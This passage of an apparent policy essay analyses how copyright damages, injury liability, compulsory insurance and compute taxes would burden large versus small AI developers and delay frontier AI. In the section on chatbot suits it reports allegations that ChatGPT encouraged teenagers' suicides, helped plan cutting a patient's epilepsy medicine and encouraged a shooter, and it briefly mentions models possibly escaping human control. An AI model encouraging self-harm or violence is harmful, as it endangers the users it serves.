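Damages and licences have different effects on competition. Damages are awarded for past copying, so the companies that copied the most have the most to lose. A licence requirement would apply to everyone who trains a new model, and a fixed price would take a larger share of an entrant's budget. It would also favour companies that already own large collections of text and video, such as Google and Meta. Incumbents would keep benefiting from models they had already trained, unless a court ordered those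 models destroyed.

Gyges thinks the present system slightly inconveniences large developers until they make their data legal, but does real harm to smaller developers and academic researchers. It also rarely benefits small copyright owners, because they can't afford to sue. Gyges would prefer a licence like the one for cover songs, which lets musicians record someone else's song without negotiating, as long as they pay a standard royalty. If developers paid 1% of their revenue for such a licence, OpenAI would have owed $130 million for 2025, and a laboratory with no sales would have owed nothing. The licence would remove the incumbents' advantage in negotiation, but it would also let every developer continue training.

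### Lawsuits as a way to slow AI

Campaigners who hope such suits will restrain AI companies want donors concerned with AI safety to pay artists' legal costs and support cases in Europe. One supporter compares this to an environmental group backing villagers who oppose a coal plant because it would spoil their view. The group's concern is carbon emissions, but both want the plant cancelled. Supporters also like that a lawsuit needs no new law or international treaty, and that companies cannot weaken it by lobbying.

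Critics reply that developers can pay the artists and carry on. A court may award artists only money, even if they wanted a ban, and the authors' suit against Anthropic ended with the company paying them and keeping its models in use.

Another objection is that a failed lawsuit can set a precedent that helps developers. This has partly happened. Authors brought *Bartz* and *Kadrey* to stop developers from using their books or make them pay, and OpenAI now cites both rulings in its defence against the Times. Some critics also fear that nuisance suits would alienate AI company employees who care about safety.

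The slow pace of lawsuits may be the most serious problem. The case against Anthropic took 13 months to settle and almost two years to receive final approval. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and was still waiting for a ruling on fair use nearly three years later, by which time OpenAI had released several new generations of models.

No public evidence shows that a copyright suit has delayed a frontier model. The closest examples are the AI music start-ups Udio and Suno, which settled in late 2025 with major record companies that had sued them. Udio stopped letting users download songs and agreed to build a new service on licensed music, and Suno promised to replace its existing models with licensed ones. Both companies depended on one kind of data that a few owners controlled. A frontier developer draws on many kinds of text and can leave out a publisher that refuses to license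 its work. Losing one source might make a model slightly worse at some tasks, but outsiders would struggle to detect the difference.

A court could do more by ordering a developer to destroy a model. American law allows judges to order the destruction of illegal copies, and the Times asked for this remedy when it sued OpenAI. The Times would first have to win on fair use, then persuade the judge that the models themselves contain copies, a question on which the London and Munich courts disagreed. Retraining would take a great deal of computing time and could interrupt OpenAI's sales. But a judge has discretion to refuse the order, and could do so if money seemed enough to compensate the publishers.

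## What would liability for harm do to large and small developers?

People can also sue a developer when its product injures someone. If the damages exceed everything a small developer owns, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest of the loss. A small developer can therefore have less financial reason than a rich one to prevent a very large accident. Compulsory insurance would correct this, but most of the cost would fall on new developers.

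### The main legal rules

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take too much of a medicine. Under negligence, the patient must show that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have, for example by skipping a standard test. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting.

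Product liability makes sellers pay for injuries from defective goods. Lawyers often call it strict, but in many American states a plaintiff who claims a product's design is defective must show that a reasonable, safer design existed, which makes the rule similar to negligence. Courts can award punitive damages in addition to compensation, mostly for malicious or reckless conduct.

A developer can budget for liability as if it were a tax:

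expected yearly cost = (probability of having to pay × size of the award) + legal fees

A 1% chance each year of a $1 billion award costs a developer $10 million a year on average. Unlike a tax, this liability costs nothing in most years, but a single award may bankrupt the company. The developer can also reduce the expected cost by making its product safer. Damages resemble a variable cost because injuries tend to increase with the number of users, while legal fees are closer to a fixed cost.

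### When a developer cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this changes behaviour. Someone with $30,000 loses no more from an accident that causes $100,000 of liability than from one that causes $30,000. Such people take too little care and take up dangerous activities that they would avoid if they had to pay in full.

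Suppose several developers each run a model with a 1% chance per year of causing $10 billion of harm. A safety programme costing $30 million a year would halve that chance. It would prevent $50 million of harm a year on average, so it is worth having.

| Developer's assets | Average yearly liability without the programme | Average saving if the programme halves the risk | Adopts it under strict liability? | Adopts it under negligence? |
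|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $100 million | $50 million | Yes | Yes |
| $4 billion | $40 million | $20 million | No | Yes |
| $500 million | $5 million | $2.5 million | No | No |
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $0.25 million | No | No |

The last column assumes that courts treat the programme as reasonable care. A developer that adopts it then owes nothing if an accident happens, so the $4 billion developer compares the $30 million cost with its whole $40 million liability. Shavell proved that a negligence rule generally reduces the judgment-proof problem in this way but doesn't remove it.

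If these developers compete for the same customers, the smallest has to recover only $0.5 million a year through its prices to cover liability, while the largest has to recover $100 million. The smallest still loses a larger share of its assets on average, 1% a year compared with 0.5%. Liability can therefore leave an entrant's product too cheap for the risk it creates while burdening the entrant's owners more than those of a large developer.

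There is some evidence that companies respond to this incentive. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A large AI company could similarly leave a risky product to a start-up with little money.

The table probably exaggerates how careless a small developer would be. A start-up with $50 million in the bank may be worth $1 billion to its investors, who would lose all of that if it failed. Incumbents can also be unable to pay full damages if the accident is large enough. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

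### Making small developers pay

Shavell considered several remedies. A government could require companies to buy liability insurance or own a minimum amount of assets. It could also make related companies, such as a parent, liable for the harm. Direct safety rules help if the regulator knows what to require.

With compulsory insurance, every developer in the example would pay a premium of about $100 million for $10 billion of cover, or $50 million if it adopted the safety programme, before the insurer added its own costs and profit. The reduced premium and the programme together would cost $80 million a year. That is 0.4% of the largest developer's $20 billion budget, 16% of a $500 million budget and more than all of a $50 million budget.

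In practice, the smallest developer's model would probably be less capable and less dangerous. If it carried a hundredth of the risk, the premium without the programme would be $1 million, or 2% of the budget. Insurance priced by risk would therefore be hardest on an entrant trying to reach the frontier.

How well compulsory insurance works also depends on what insurers can observe. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company worth $200 million that has to carry $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how often the company inspects the plant, the company may inspect it less, because the insurer will pay for an accident. Insurers of AI developers may have the same difficulty, since outsiders rarely see the research and internal tests that make up much of a developer's safety work.

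A minimum-asset rule is cruder. In another of Shavell's examples, a chemical plant's expected harm is about $100,000, but it could cause several million dollars of damage. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude operators who could easily pay for the expected harm. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) repeats the warning that such rules may wrongly shut out companies with few assets.

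In the early 2000s, Texas introduced a requirement of this kind, making oil and gas producers obtain financial guarantees against environmental damage. Judson Boomhower found in a 2019 study that small producers caused less pollution and pumped less oil afterwards. About one producer in twenty left the market at once, and these were mostly small companies with poor environmental records. Larger companies with better records took over most of their production, which left the industry safer and more concentrated.

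In a 2024 article, the law professor Gabriel Weil argued for strict liability for dangerous AI systems. Because some disasters would be so large that no court could make the developer pay for them, Weil also proposed punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. The developer would then pay for the catastrophe it risked, whether or not it had acted maliciously.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing $10 trillion of harm, an average of $1 billion a year. It also has a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss that causes $20 million of harm. To charge the developer for the larger risk, a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages whenever a near miss happened:

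punitive damages = average yearly harm that no court could compensate / yearly chance of a near miss

The table gives the average yearly cost of each remedy as a share of each developer's budget. It assumes that each developer's assets equal its yearly budget and that their models are equally dangerous.

| Rule | $20 billion developer | $500 million developer | $50 million developer |
|---|---|---|---|
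| Strict liability in the first example | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| The same, with compulsory insurance and the safety programme | 0.4% | 16% | 160% |
| Punitive damages for near misses | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, with compulsory insurance | 5% | 200% | 2,000% |

Without insurance, the smallest developer would pay only $5 million a year on average for a risk that ought to cost it $1 billion. Weil therefore proposes combining punitive damages with compulsory insurance. This would give insurers a reason to demand safer models, but only the largest developers could afford the premiums for a model this dangerous.

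Courts may not accept such awards. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and in this example they are 500 times the compensation. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts' estimates differ enormously.

### Suits over chatbots

The first prominent case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and treated the chatbot app as a product for product liability purposes. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit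 linked to teen suicide* (2026).

The settlement also covered Google and Character.AI's two founders (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Google had hired the founders and licensed the start-up's technology in 2024. The defendants also settled related cases in Colorado, New York and Texas, but the court papers did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026).

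By October 2026, Character.AI was bankrupt. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) mentions both the lawsuits and the company's struggle to earn revenue, so the suits may have contributed without being the main cause. The case also shows why plaintiffs sue a start-up's rich partners, since Google could still pay after Character.AI had failed.

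OpenAI faces many more cases. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility. It introduced parental controls the month after the suit, which suggests that legal or public pressure can change a product quickly.

California courts have since combined many of the cases into one proceeding. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families in a San Francisco courtroom who were still waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible. The newer plaintiffs include the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, announced his case in October as one of three negligence suits.

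Other suits test how far a developer's responsibility extends. One couple alleges that ChatGPT designed a plan for their daughter to reduce the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Another plaintiff blames the chatbot for encouraging the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept that defence, developers will owe much less for crimes that other people choose to commit.

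Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Iowa objects to OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents as well. Courts in nine states will therefore consider many of the same allegations in parallel. If each case cost $12 million a year to defend, the total would be $108 million, or 0.5% of a $20 billion budget but 22% of a $500 million one.

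In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $16.8 billion to settle claims by 47 states over teenagers' use of social media (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*). The maximum is 84% of the largest imaginary developer's yearly budget. Only a company with large profits from another business could pay that much and keep its AI research going. The states would also have had little reason to demand such a sum from a start-up.

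### Using injury suits to slow development

As with copyright suits, some people who want to slow AI have proposed that a charity pay the victims' lawyers. They hope successful cases would scare off investors and new companies. Critics answer that each case could cost millions of dollars, end in a confidential settlement and mainly frighten small start-ups.

Lawsuits also direct a developer's safety work towards the harms most likely to cost it money. The chatbot cases give OpenAI good reason to protect teenagers, but much less reason to study whether a future model could escape human control.

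A suit filed in November 2026 tries to avoid both problems. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other non-profit groups joined, asks a San Francisco court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It alleges that the companies have no reliable way to control their models, and that "Defendants must be stopped". The groups want an order rather than damages, so the companies could not pay and continue. A broad order would slow the five leaders and leave entrants free to catch up. But a judge may be reluctant to decide the future of an industry under a consumer-protection law.

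### New laws on liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and holds manufacturers strictly liable for defects. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses.

Under the directive, a victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. This should make suits against AI developers easier to win. The directive also stops countries from capping a manufacturer's total liability for identical defective items, which they could previously do at €70 million or more.

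The directive gives small developers only limited relief. A small company that supplies software for someone else's product can agree by contract that the manufacturer won't recover compensation from it, but victims can still sue the small company directly. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. This exemption may protect hobbyists and academics, but probably not a company such as DeepSeek that releases open-weight models as part of its business.

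If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or European representative can also be liable. A representative who might have to pay for an American start-up's mistakes is likely to ask for a deposit or proof of insurance. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product-liability rules. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers who publish specified technical information from some suits over mistakes made by doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use AI. Like the token-tax bills, both will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass them.

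Since January 2026, California has barred developers from defending themselves by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Another state law sets safety rules for companion chatbots and lets people injured by violations claim at least $1,000 per violation. Neither law exempts developers with low revenue, unlike the state's frontier safety statute.

A limit on liability can favour large developers if smaller ones don't qualify for it. An Illinois bill introduced in 2026, SB 3444, would shield frontier developers from liability for catastrophes that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published safety reports. As introduced, it would cover only models that cost more than $100 million in compute, so a smaller developer would remain fully liable for the same kind of accident.

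### Implants, aircraft and vaccines

Other industries have faced sharp rises in liability, and some later received legal protection.

| Industry | What changed | Companies | Innovation and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical implants | Patients sued DuPont, a supplier, after an implant maker went bankrupt in 1990 | Large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants | Implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents on other medical devices |
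| Small aircraft | Suits grew until a 1994 law barred most claims over planes more than 18 years old | Cessna stopped making piston planes in 1986 and returned after the law passed | Accidents became less likely once a plane passed the age limit |
| Whooping-cough vaccine | Suits rose until a 1986 law created a compensation fund | Two of three American makers left | A vaccine with fewer side effects reached the American market in 1991 |

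The implant case began with Vitek, a small company whose jaw implants contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. The implants broke down inside patients, and Vitek could not pay. DuPont eventually won the suits against it, but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defense. DuPont and other large suppliers decided that sales to implant makers were not worth the risk. In a 2022 study, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo measured the resulting fall in patents, but found no significant fall in the suppliers' own patents on polymers. Congress gave suppliers more protection in 1998.

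The DuPont case is the closest parallel to an AI start-up that depends on a large partner. Google's part in the Character.AI settlement could make technology companies more careful about whom they license models to or invest in. OpenAI and Google are less likely to withdraw altogether, because selling access to models is a main part of their AI business, whereas implants were a trivial part of DuPont's sales. They could instead refuse to serve start-ups with risky products, such as chatbots for therapy.

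Aircraft makers had a different problem because they were liable for every plane they had ever sold, including some that were decades old. American companies delivered about 17,800 small planes in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Deliveries recovered to about 2,800 in 2000, after the new law. Liability contributed to the collapse, but so did fuel prices, high interest rates and a large supply of used planes.

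Older companies were liable for more old planes, so in this respect liability favoured entrants, and the 1994 law mostly helped incumbents. But the law did not prevent new competition. Cirrus, which won approval for its first factory-built plane in 1998, became a leading manufacturer and fitted its planes with whole-aircraft parachutes.

Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that accidents became less likely once a plane passed the 18-year limit, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. This result may not apply to chatbots, since a teenager or a patient has far less control over the danger than a pilot.

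Vaccine makers faced a more extreme version of the same pressure. According to the US Supreme Court in a 2011 case, people filed nine suits over the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. The last remaining American manufacturer estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

The 1986 law replaced most of these suits with a fund that compensates injured people without requiring proof of fault. The fund is financed by a tax on each dose, now 75 cents for each disease the dose prevents. Every maker pays the same predictable rate instead of bearing an unpredictable risk. A similar fund for AI injuries would be much easier for entrants to plan for than lawsuits. But an equal tax on all developers would give none of them a reason to be safer than its rivals.

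Liability can sometimes encourage innovation. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that moderate liability costs went together with more research, and very high costs with less. At the average level in their data, liability increased research spending relative to sales by about 15%. Galasso and Luo found in 2017 that inventors patented fewer medical devices after American states limited doctors' liability. Doctors who risk a lawsuit will pay more for equipment that makes mistakes less likely.

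The vaccine and implant cases show that very large or unpredictable liability can drive companies out of a market. Most of the companies that left were large firms rather than small entrants. They had plenty to lose and other products to sell, so their exit is what the judgment-proof theory would predict. The largest frontier AI developers, however, expect enormous profits from AI, so they would tolerate far more liability before leaving.

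### What insurers will cover

Some insurers have refused to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that uses them can sell a business ordinary liability cover without paying for injuries that the business's chatbot causes. In late 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans at that time to use them.

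Even the leading developers can buy only limited insurance. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. That is less than 2% of Meta's social-media settlement. Anthropic warns that its current policies may not be sufficient (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its insurance did not cover all of its copyright settlement, and insuring its directors against lawsuits is becoming more expensive (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

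A law that required $10 billion of insurance would be close to a ban, because no insurer has offered anything near that amount for AI. If lawmakers let companies set aside their own money instead, the largest developers might qualify, but almost no new developer would.

Insurance also affects entrants that are not legally required to have it. Hospitals and banks often ask suppliers for proof of insurance before signing a contract. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay certain legal losses of another company without limit. A start-up with $50 million could make the same promise, but a careful customer would not believe that it could pay.

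Specialist insurers have begun to fill the gap. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure AI systems, has offered cover of up to $50 million to companies that pass its safety audit. Few prices are public, but if an insurer charged 5% of the maximum payout, $20 million of cover would cost $1 million a year, or 2% of the smallest developer's budget. An insurer with no past claims to study may charge a newcomer more or offer it less cover. An outside audit can partly replace a track record, although the newcomer has to pay for the audit before it knows whether it will pass.

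## How much would higher costs slow the frontier?

A 10% tax on compute would probably delay frontier AI by a few weeks, and a 100% tax by a few months. The delays would be short because the compute that leading developers can afford has been growing about fourfold a year, so a company that can buy a tenth fewer chips because of a tax would soon make up the difference. The delays would be longer if higher costs also slowed the industry's growth, and shorter if developers found more efficient methods or moved their research abroad.

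### A simple estimate

Suppose the compute a developer can afford grows by a factor *g* each year. A tax at rate *t* divides the amount it buys by (1 + *t*) to the power *e*, where *e* measures how strongly the developer responds to price. It then reaches any given amount of compute later than it would have without the tax:

delay in years = *e* × ln(1 + *t*) / ln(*g*)

A developer with a fixed budget has an *e* of 1, because a 100% tax halves the compute its money can buy. If its compute quadruples every year, and so doubles every six months, the 100% tax puts it six months behind and a 10% tax puts it 25 days behind.

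The formula can also be used to estimate roughly how much other costs would delay a developer. The $10 million safety team in the earlier example takes 0.05% of a $20 billion budget. A developer that cut its compute by the same percentage would fall about three hours behind. For a developer with a $500 million budget, the same team takes 2%, and an equal cut in compute would put it about five days behind.

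The table uses several current growth rates, with *e* set to 1. The figures come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| What is growing | Growth per year | Delay from a 10% tax | Delay from a 100% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 22 days | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023–2025 | 4 times | 25 days | 6 months |
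| The world's stock of AI compute, 2025 | 3 times | 32 days | 7.6 months |
| AI compute sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 38 days | 9.1 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times | 87 days | 21 months |

OpenAI's growth rate is probably the best guide to the effect of a tax on R&D compute, because the first row covers only individual training runs. The last row applies to a developer whose spending has stopped growing, so only better chips increase its compute.

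Growth in frontier developers' compute may well slow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the chip industry, which already depends on AI investment of nearly $1 trillion a year. With slower growth, the same tax might cause a longer delay than it would today.

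A constant tax delays every later milestone by the same amount, unless it also lowers the growth rate. It could do that if lower profits attracted less investment, leaving less money for research the following year. The next table is based on guesses that a 10% tax would cut yearly growth from 4 times to 3.8 times and a 100% tax would cut it to 3 times.

| When the developer would reach a milestone without the tax | 10% tax, same growth | 10% tax, slower growth | 100% tax, same growth | 100% tax, slower growth |
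|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 25 days late | 40 days late | 6 months late | 11 months late |
| In 3 years | 25 days late | 68 days late | 6 months late | 17 months late |
| In 5 years | 25 days late | 96 days late | 6 months late | 23 months late |

Even a modest cut in growth soon matters more than the initial loss of compute.

### How strongly does research respond to its price?

Most of the evidence comes from tax credits, which make research cheaper. In a 2002 study of nine rich countries, Nicholas Bloom, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen found that a 10% fall in the cost of research increased the amount of research by about 1% in the short run and almost 10% in the long run. If companies respond to a tax in the same way, *e* would be about 0.1 at first and eventually about 1. With an *e* of 0.1, a 100% tax delays a developer by only 18 days.

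Companies adjust slowly to higher costs because they have already hired staff and signed contracts. Anthropic, for example, cannot cancel most of its commitments to buy computing capacity. If lawmakers repealed a tax after a year or two, companies might never make most of these adjustments.

Small companies may respond more to higher costs. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that smaller British companies responded particularly strongly to tax relief, which they linked to these companies' difficulty raising money. Suppose *e* is 0.3 for an incumbent and 1 for an entrant, and both would quadruple their compute each year without a tax. A 100% tax would delay the incumbent by about two months and the entrant by six, so the entrant would fall four months further behind.

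These studies mostly cover fairly small price changes in ordinary research, where salaries are a large part of the cost. AI investors expect unusually high returns. If they expect $100 of research to bring in $300, a 10% tax on that spending still leaves them with a profit of $190, so they have no reason to cancel the work. Even a 100% tax leaves a profit of $100. But investors' money is limited, and a developer that cannot raise more to cover the tax has to buy less compute, however profitable it expects its research to be.

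A shortage of chips can also weaken the effect of higher costs. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour of chip time had risen by about 30% that year, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept expanding quickly. This shows that the two companies could absorb a rise three times as large as a 10% tax. It does not prove that they ignore prices, because their own demand probably caused much of the increase.

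If chipmakers cannot quickly change how much they produce, a tax on all AI compute mainly reduces the price sellers receive. If the elasticity of supply is 0.2 and buyers have an *e* of 1, buyers would pay only about a sixth of a 10% tax, and the delay would shrink from 25 days to about four. A tax on frontier research alone would not have this weakness, because sellers could rent the same chips to other customers rather than lower their prices.

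### Better algorithms

A developer can also respond to expensive compute by using it more efficiently. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, training efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.7 each year. The uncertainty is large, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year.

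A 100% tax would delay a given level of capability by six months if only compute were growing, at 4 times a year. If efficiency also improves 2 to 6 times a year whatever the tax, the two together grow 8 to 24 times a year, and the delay would fall to between 2.6 and 4 months.

However, efficiency gains may depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that better methods made large training runs about 3,360 times more efficient over roughly a decade, but that improvements that work equally well at any size contributed a factor of only 2.6. Most of the gain came from methods that help large models more than small ones, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. For very small models, the gain may have been only 20-fold.

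A tax that keeps models smaller would therefore make the newer methods less useful. If all efficiency gains depended on size in this way, the delay from a 100% tax would return to six months. A tax on R&D compute could delay progress further by limiting the experiments that produce new methods.

Efficiency now seems to matter a great deal at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who attributes much of the recent acceleration to efficiency rather than to the amount of compute. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train.

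At the prices used earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $210 million. A 10% tax would add $21 million, about 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. A tax on final training runs alone would hardly slow the company.

Under a tax on FLOP, a developer that halves the FLOP needed for a task also halves its tax on that task. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, raise this as an objection, because the AI still replaces as much human work while the state collects less. For someone who wants to slow AI, the larger drawback is that the tax gives developers another reason to look for more efficient methods.

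### Moving research abroad

A tax may reduce research in one place mainly by moving it to another, which economists call leakage. In a 2009 study of research tax credits in American states, Daniel Wilson found that a 1% fall in a state's research costs increased research there by about 2.5% in the long run, while a 1% fall in other states' costs reduced it by about the same amount. The credits moved research between states but seem to have added little to the national total.

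Inventors also respond to taxes. In a 2016 study, Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva examined the most productive inventors in several rich countries. When a country let top earners keep 1% more of their income, the number of these inventors from abroad rose by about 1%, but the number of domestic ones rose by only 0.03%. Irwin and colleagues cite this as evidence that innovative companies move to countries with lower taxes, but the study was about individual inventors and personal income taxes.

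In a later study of the United States in the twentieth century, Akcigit, Stantcheva and two co-authors found that higher personal and corporate taxes reduced patenting in a state. Inventors moving to other states explained only part of the fall. The response was weaker where many inventors in the same field worked close together, so it would probably be weaker in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

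These findings may understate how easily AI research can move. A compute tax does not reduce a researcher's salary, and a developer can run its experiments in a foreign data centre while its staff stay where they are. It can do this quickly if there is spare capacity abroad. Otherwise it would need a new data centre, and Epoch AI estimates that one using a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build.

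A government could instead tax all the compute a domestic company controls, wherever it is. To avoid the tax, the company would have to move its headquarters or hand the research to a separate foreign company. Irwin and colleagues propose charging token taxes in the country where the customer is, but this does not work for research because an experiment has no customer.

### President Trump's plan to tax foreign data centres

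On 20 November 2026, President Trump said that American technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries. According to Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, he gave no details of how the government would enforce the tax and had not yet told his own officials. Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, adds that he did not say when it would start or which companies it would cover. A new tax would normally need an act of Congress.

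Trump wants to keep data centres and their jobs in the United States, and argues that China would otherwise take them. He said his administration would not allow a planned data centre in Finland. *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Google had committed €13 billion to computing infrastructure and related assets in Finland, and that in October Amazon announced an €18 billion investment in Germany, part of it for data centres.

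The plan would slow AI only if companies could not easily build in America instead. Suppose the tax is 50% and a developer wants to put a fifth of its new compute abroad. If it has no alternative, its average costs rise by 10%, which means a delay of 25 days under the simple formula. If it can build the same capacity in America for 5% more, its average costs rise by only 1%, and the delay is less than three days. Building in America may become harder, because voters in several states approved limits on data-centre construction in the November elections.

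Combined with a domestic compute tax, the plan would make it more expensive to avoid that tax by moving machines abroad. Foreign companies could still build data centres and rent them to American developers, unless the law also covered those who rent. Google and Amazon would probably lose more than a small developer, which rents what it needs and could choose a foreign supplier.

### Foreign rivals and open-weight models

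If one country slows its developers while a foreign rival keeps its pace, this can delay the world's frontier by no more than the time the rival was originally behind the leader. A 100% tax that delayed American companies by six months would use up most of their lead over a rival seven months behind. A heavier tax would mainly let the rival overtake them.

The Chinese model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tests in October 2026, but its developer may be partly following American discoveries. A rival fully limits the delay only if it could make the same progress alone.

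Chinese developers also have trouble getting enough advanced chips. Deutscher describes reports that some of them train models in countries such as Malaysia, where data centres have chips that American law bars from export to China. In November, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas AI facilities, and at least two chipmakers reportedly suspended some shipments. If these rules work, an American tax would help Chinese rivals less.

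Companies could also avoid a tax by running open-weight models themselves. Irwin and colleagues admit that a cloud provider cannot check the token use of a company that hosts its own model, and they suggest research on an international register of advanced chips. A register might help tax offices find large sites, but it would not stop a foreign developer from releasing a better model for free.

### Progress that builds up during a restriction

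Some of the progress that a restriction prevents may happen quickly once the restriction ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it, which can be measured in training compute. How much an overhang matters depends on whether progress after the restriction resumes at its old pace or jumps towards the level it would have reached without the restriction.

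If a developer with an *e* of 1 pays a constant 100% tax for two years, it has half the compute it would otherwise have throughout, so it can only double its compute immediately when the tax ends. If a government instead freezes the developer's compute for two years while the amount the developer could afford quadruples each year, the developer could increase its compute 16-fold when the freeze ends. Better algorithms might also make each FLOP seven times as useful by then. The developer would still need enough chips and money for the full 16-fold increase, but it could take many of the chips from work for customers.

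OpenAI may have made up much of a two-year delay in pretraining, the first main stage of training, within months, though no government restriction caused the delay. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how well OpenAI's models predict text from the company's own code after pretraining. The error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and unused compute almost at once. gw offers this only as the simplest explanation, and AI's growing part in research might also have contributed.

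A large overhang makes a restriction harder to enforce. As chips and algorithms improve, more companies and countries can afford to reach the forbidden level, and each would gain more by doing so. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes the same danger in a long international pause. If one country suspects that another is about to break the agreement, it has a reason to break it first.

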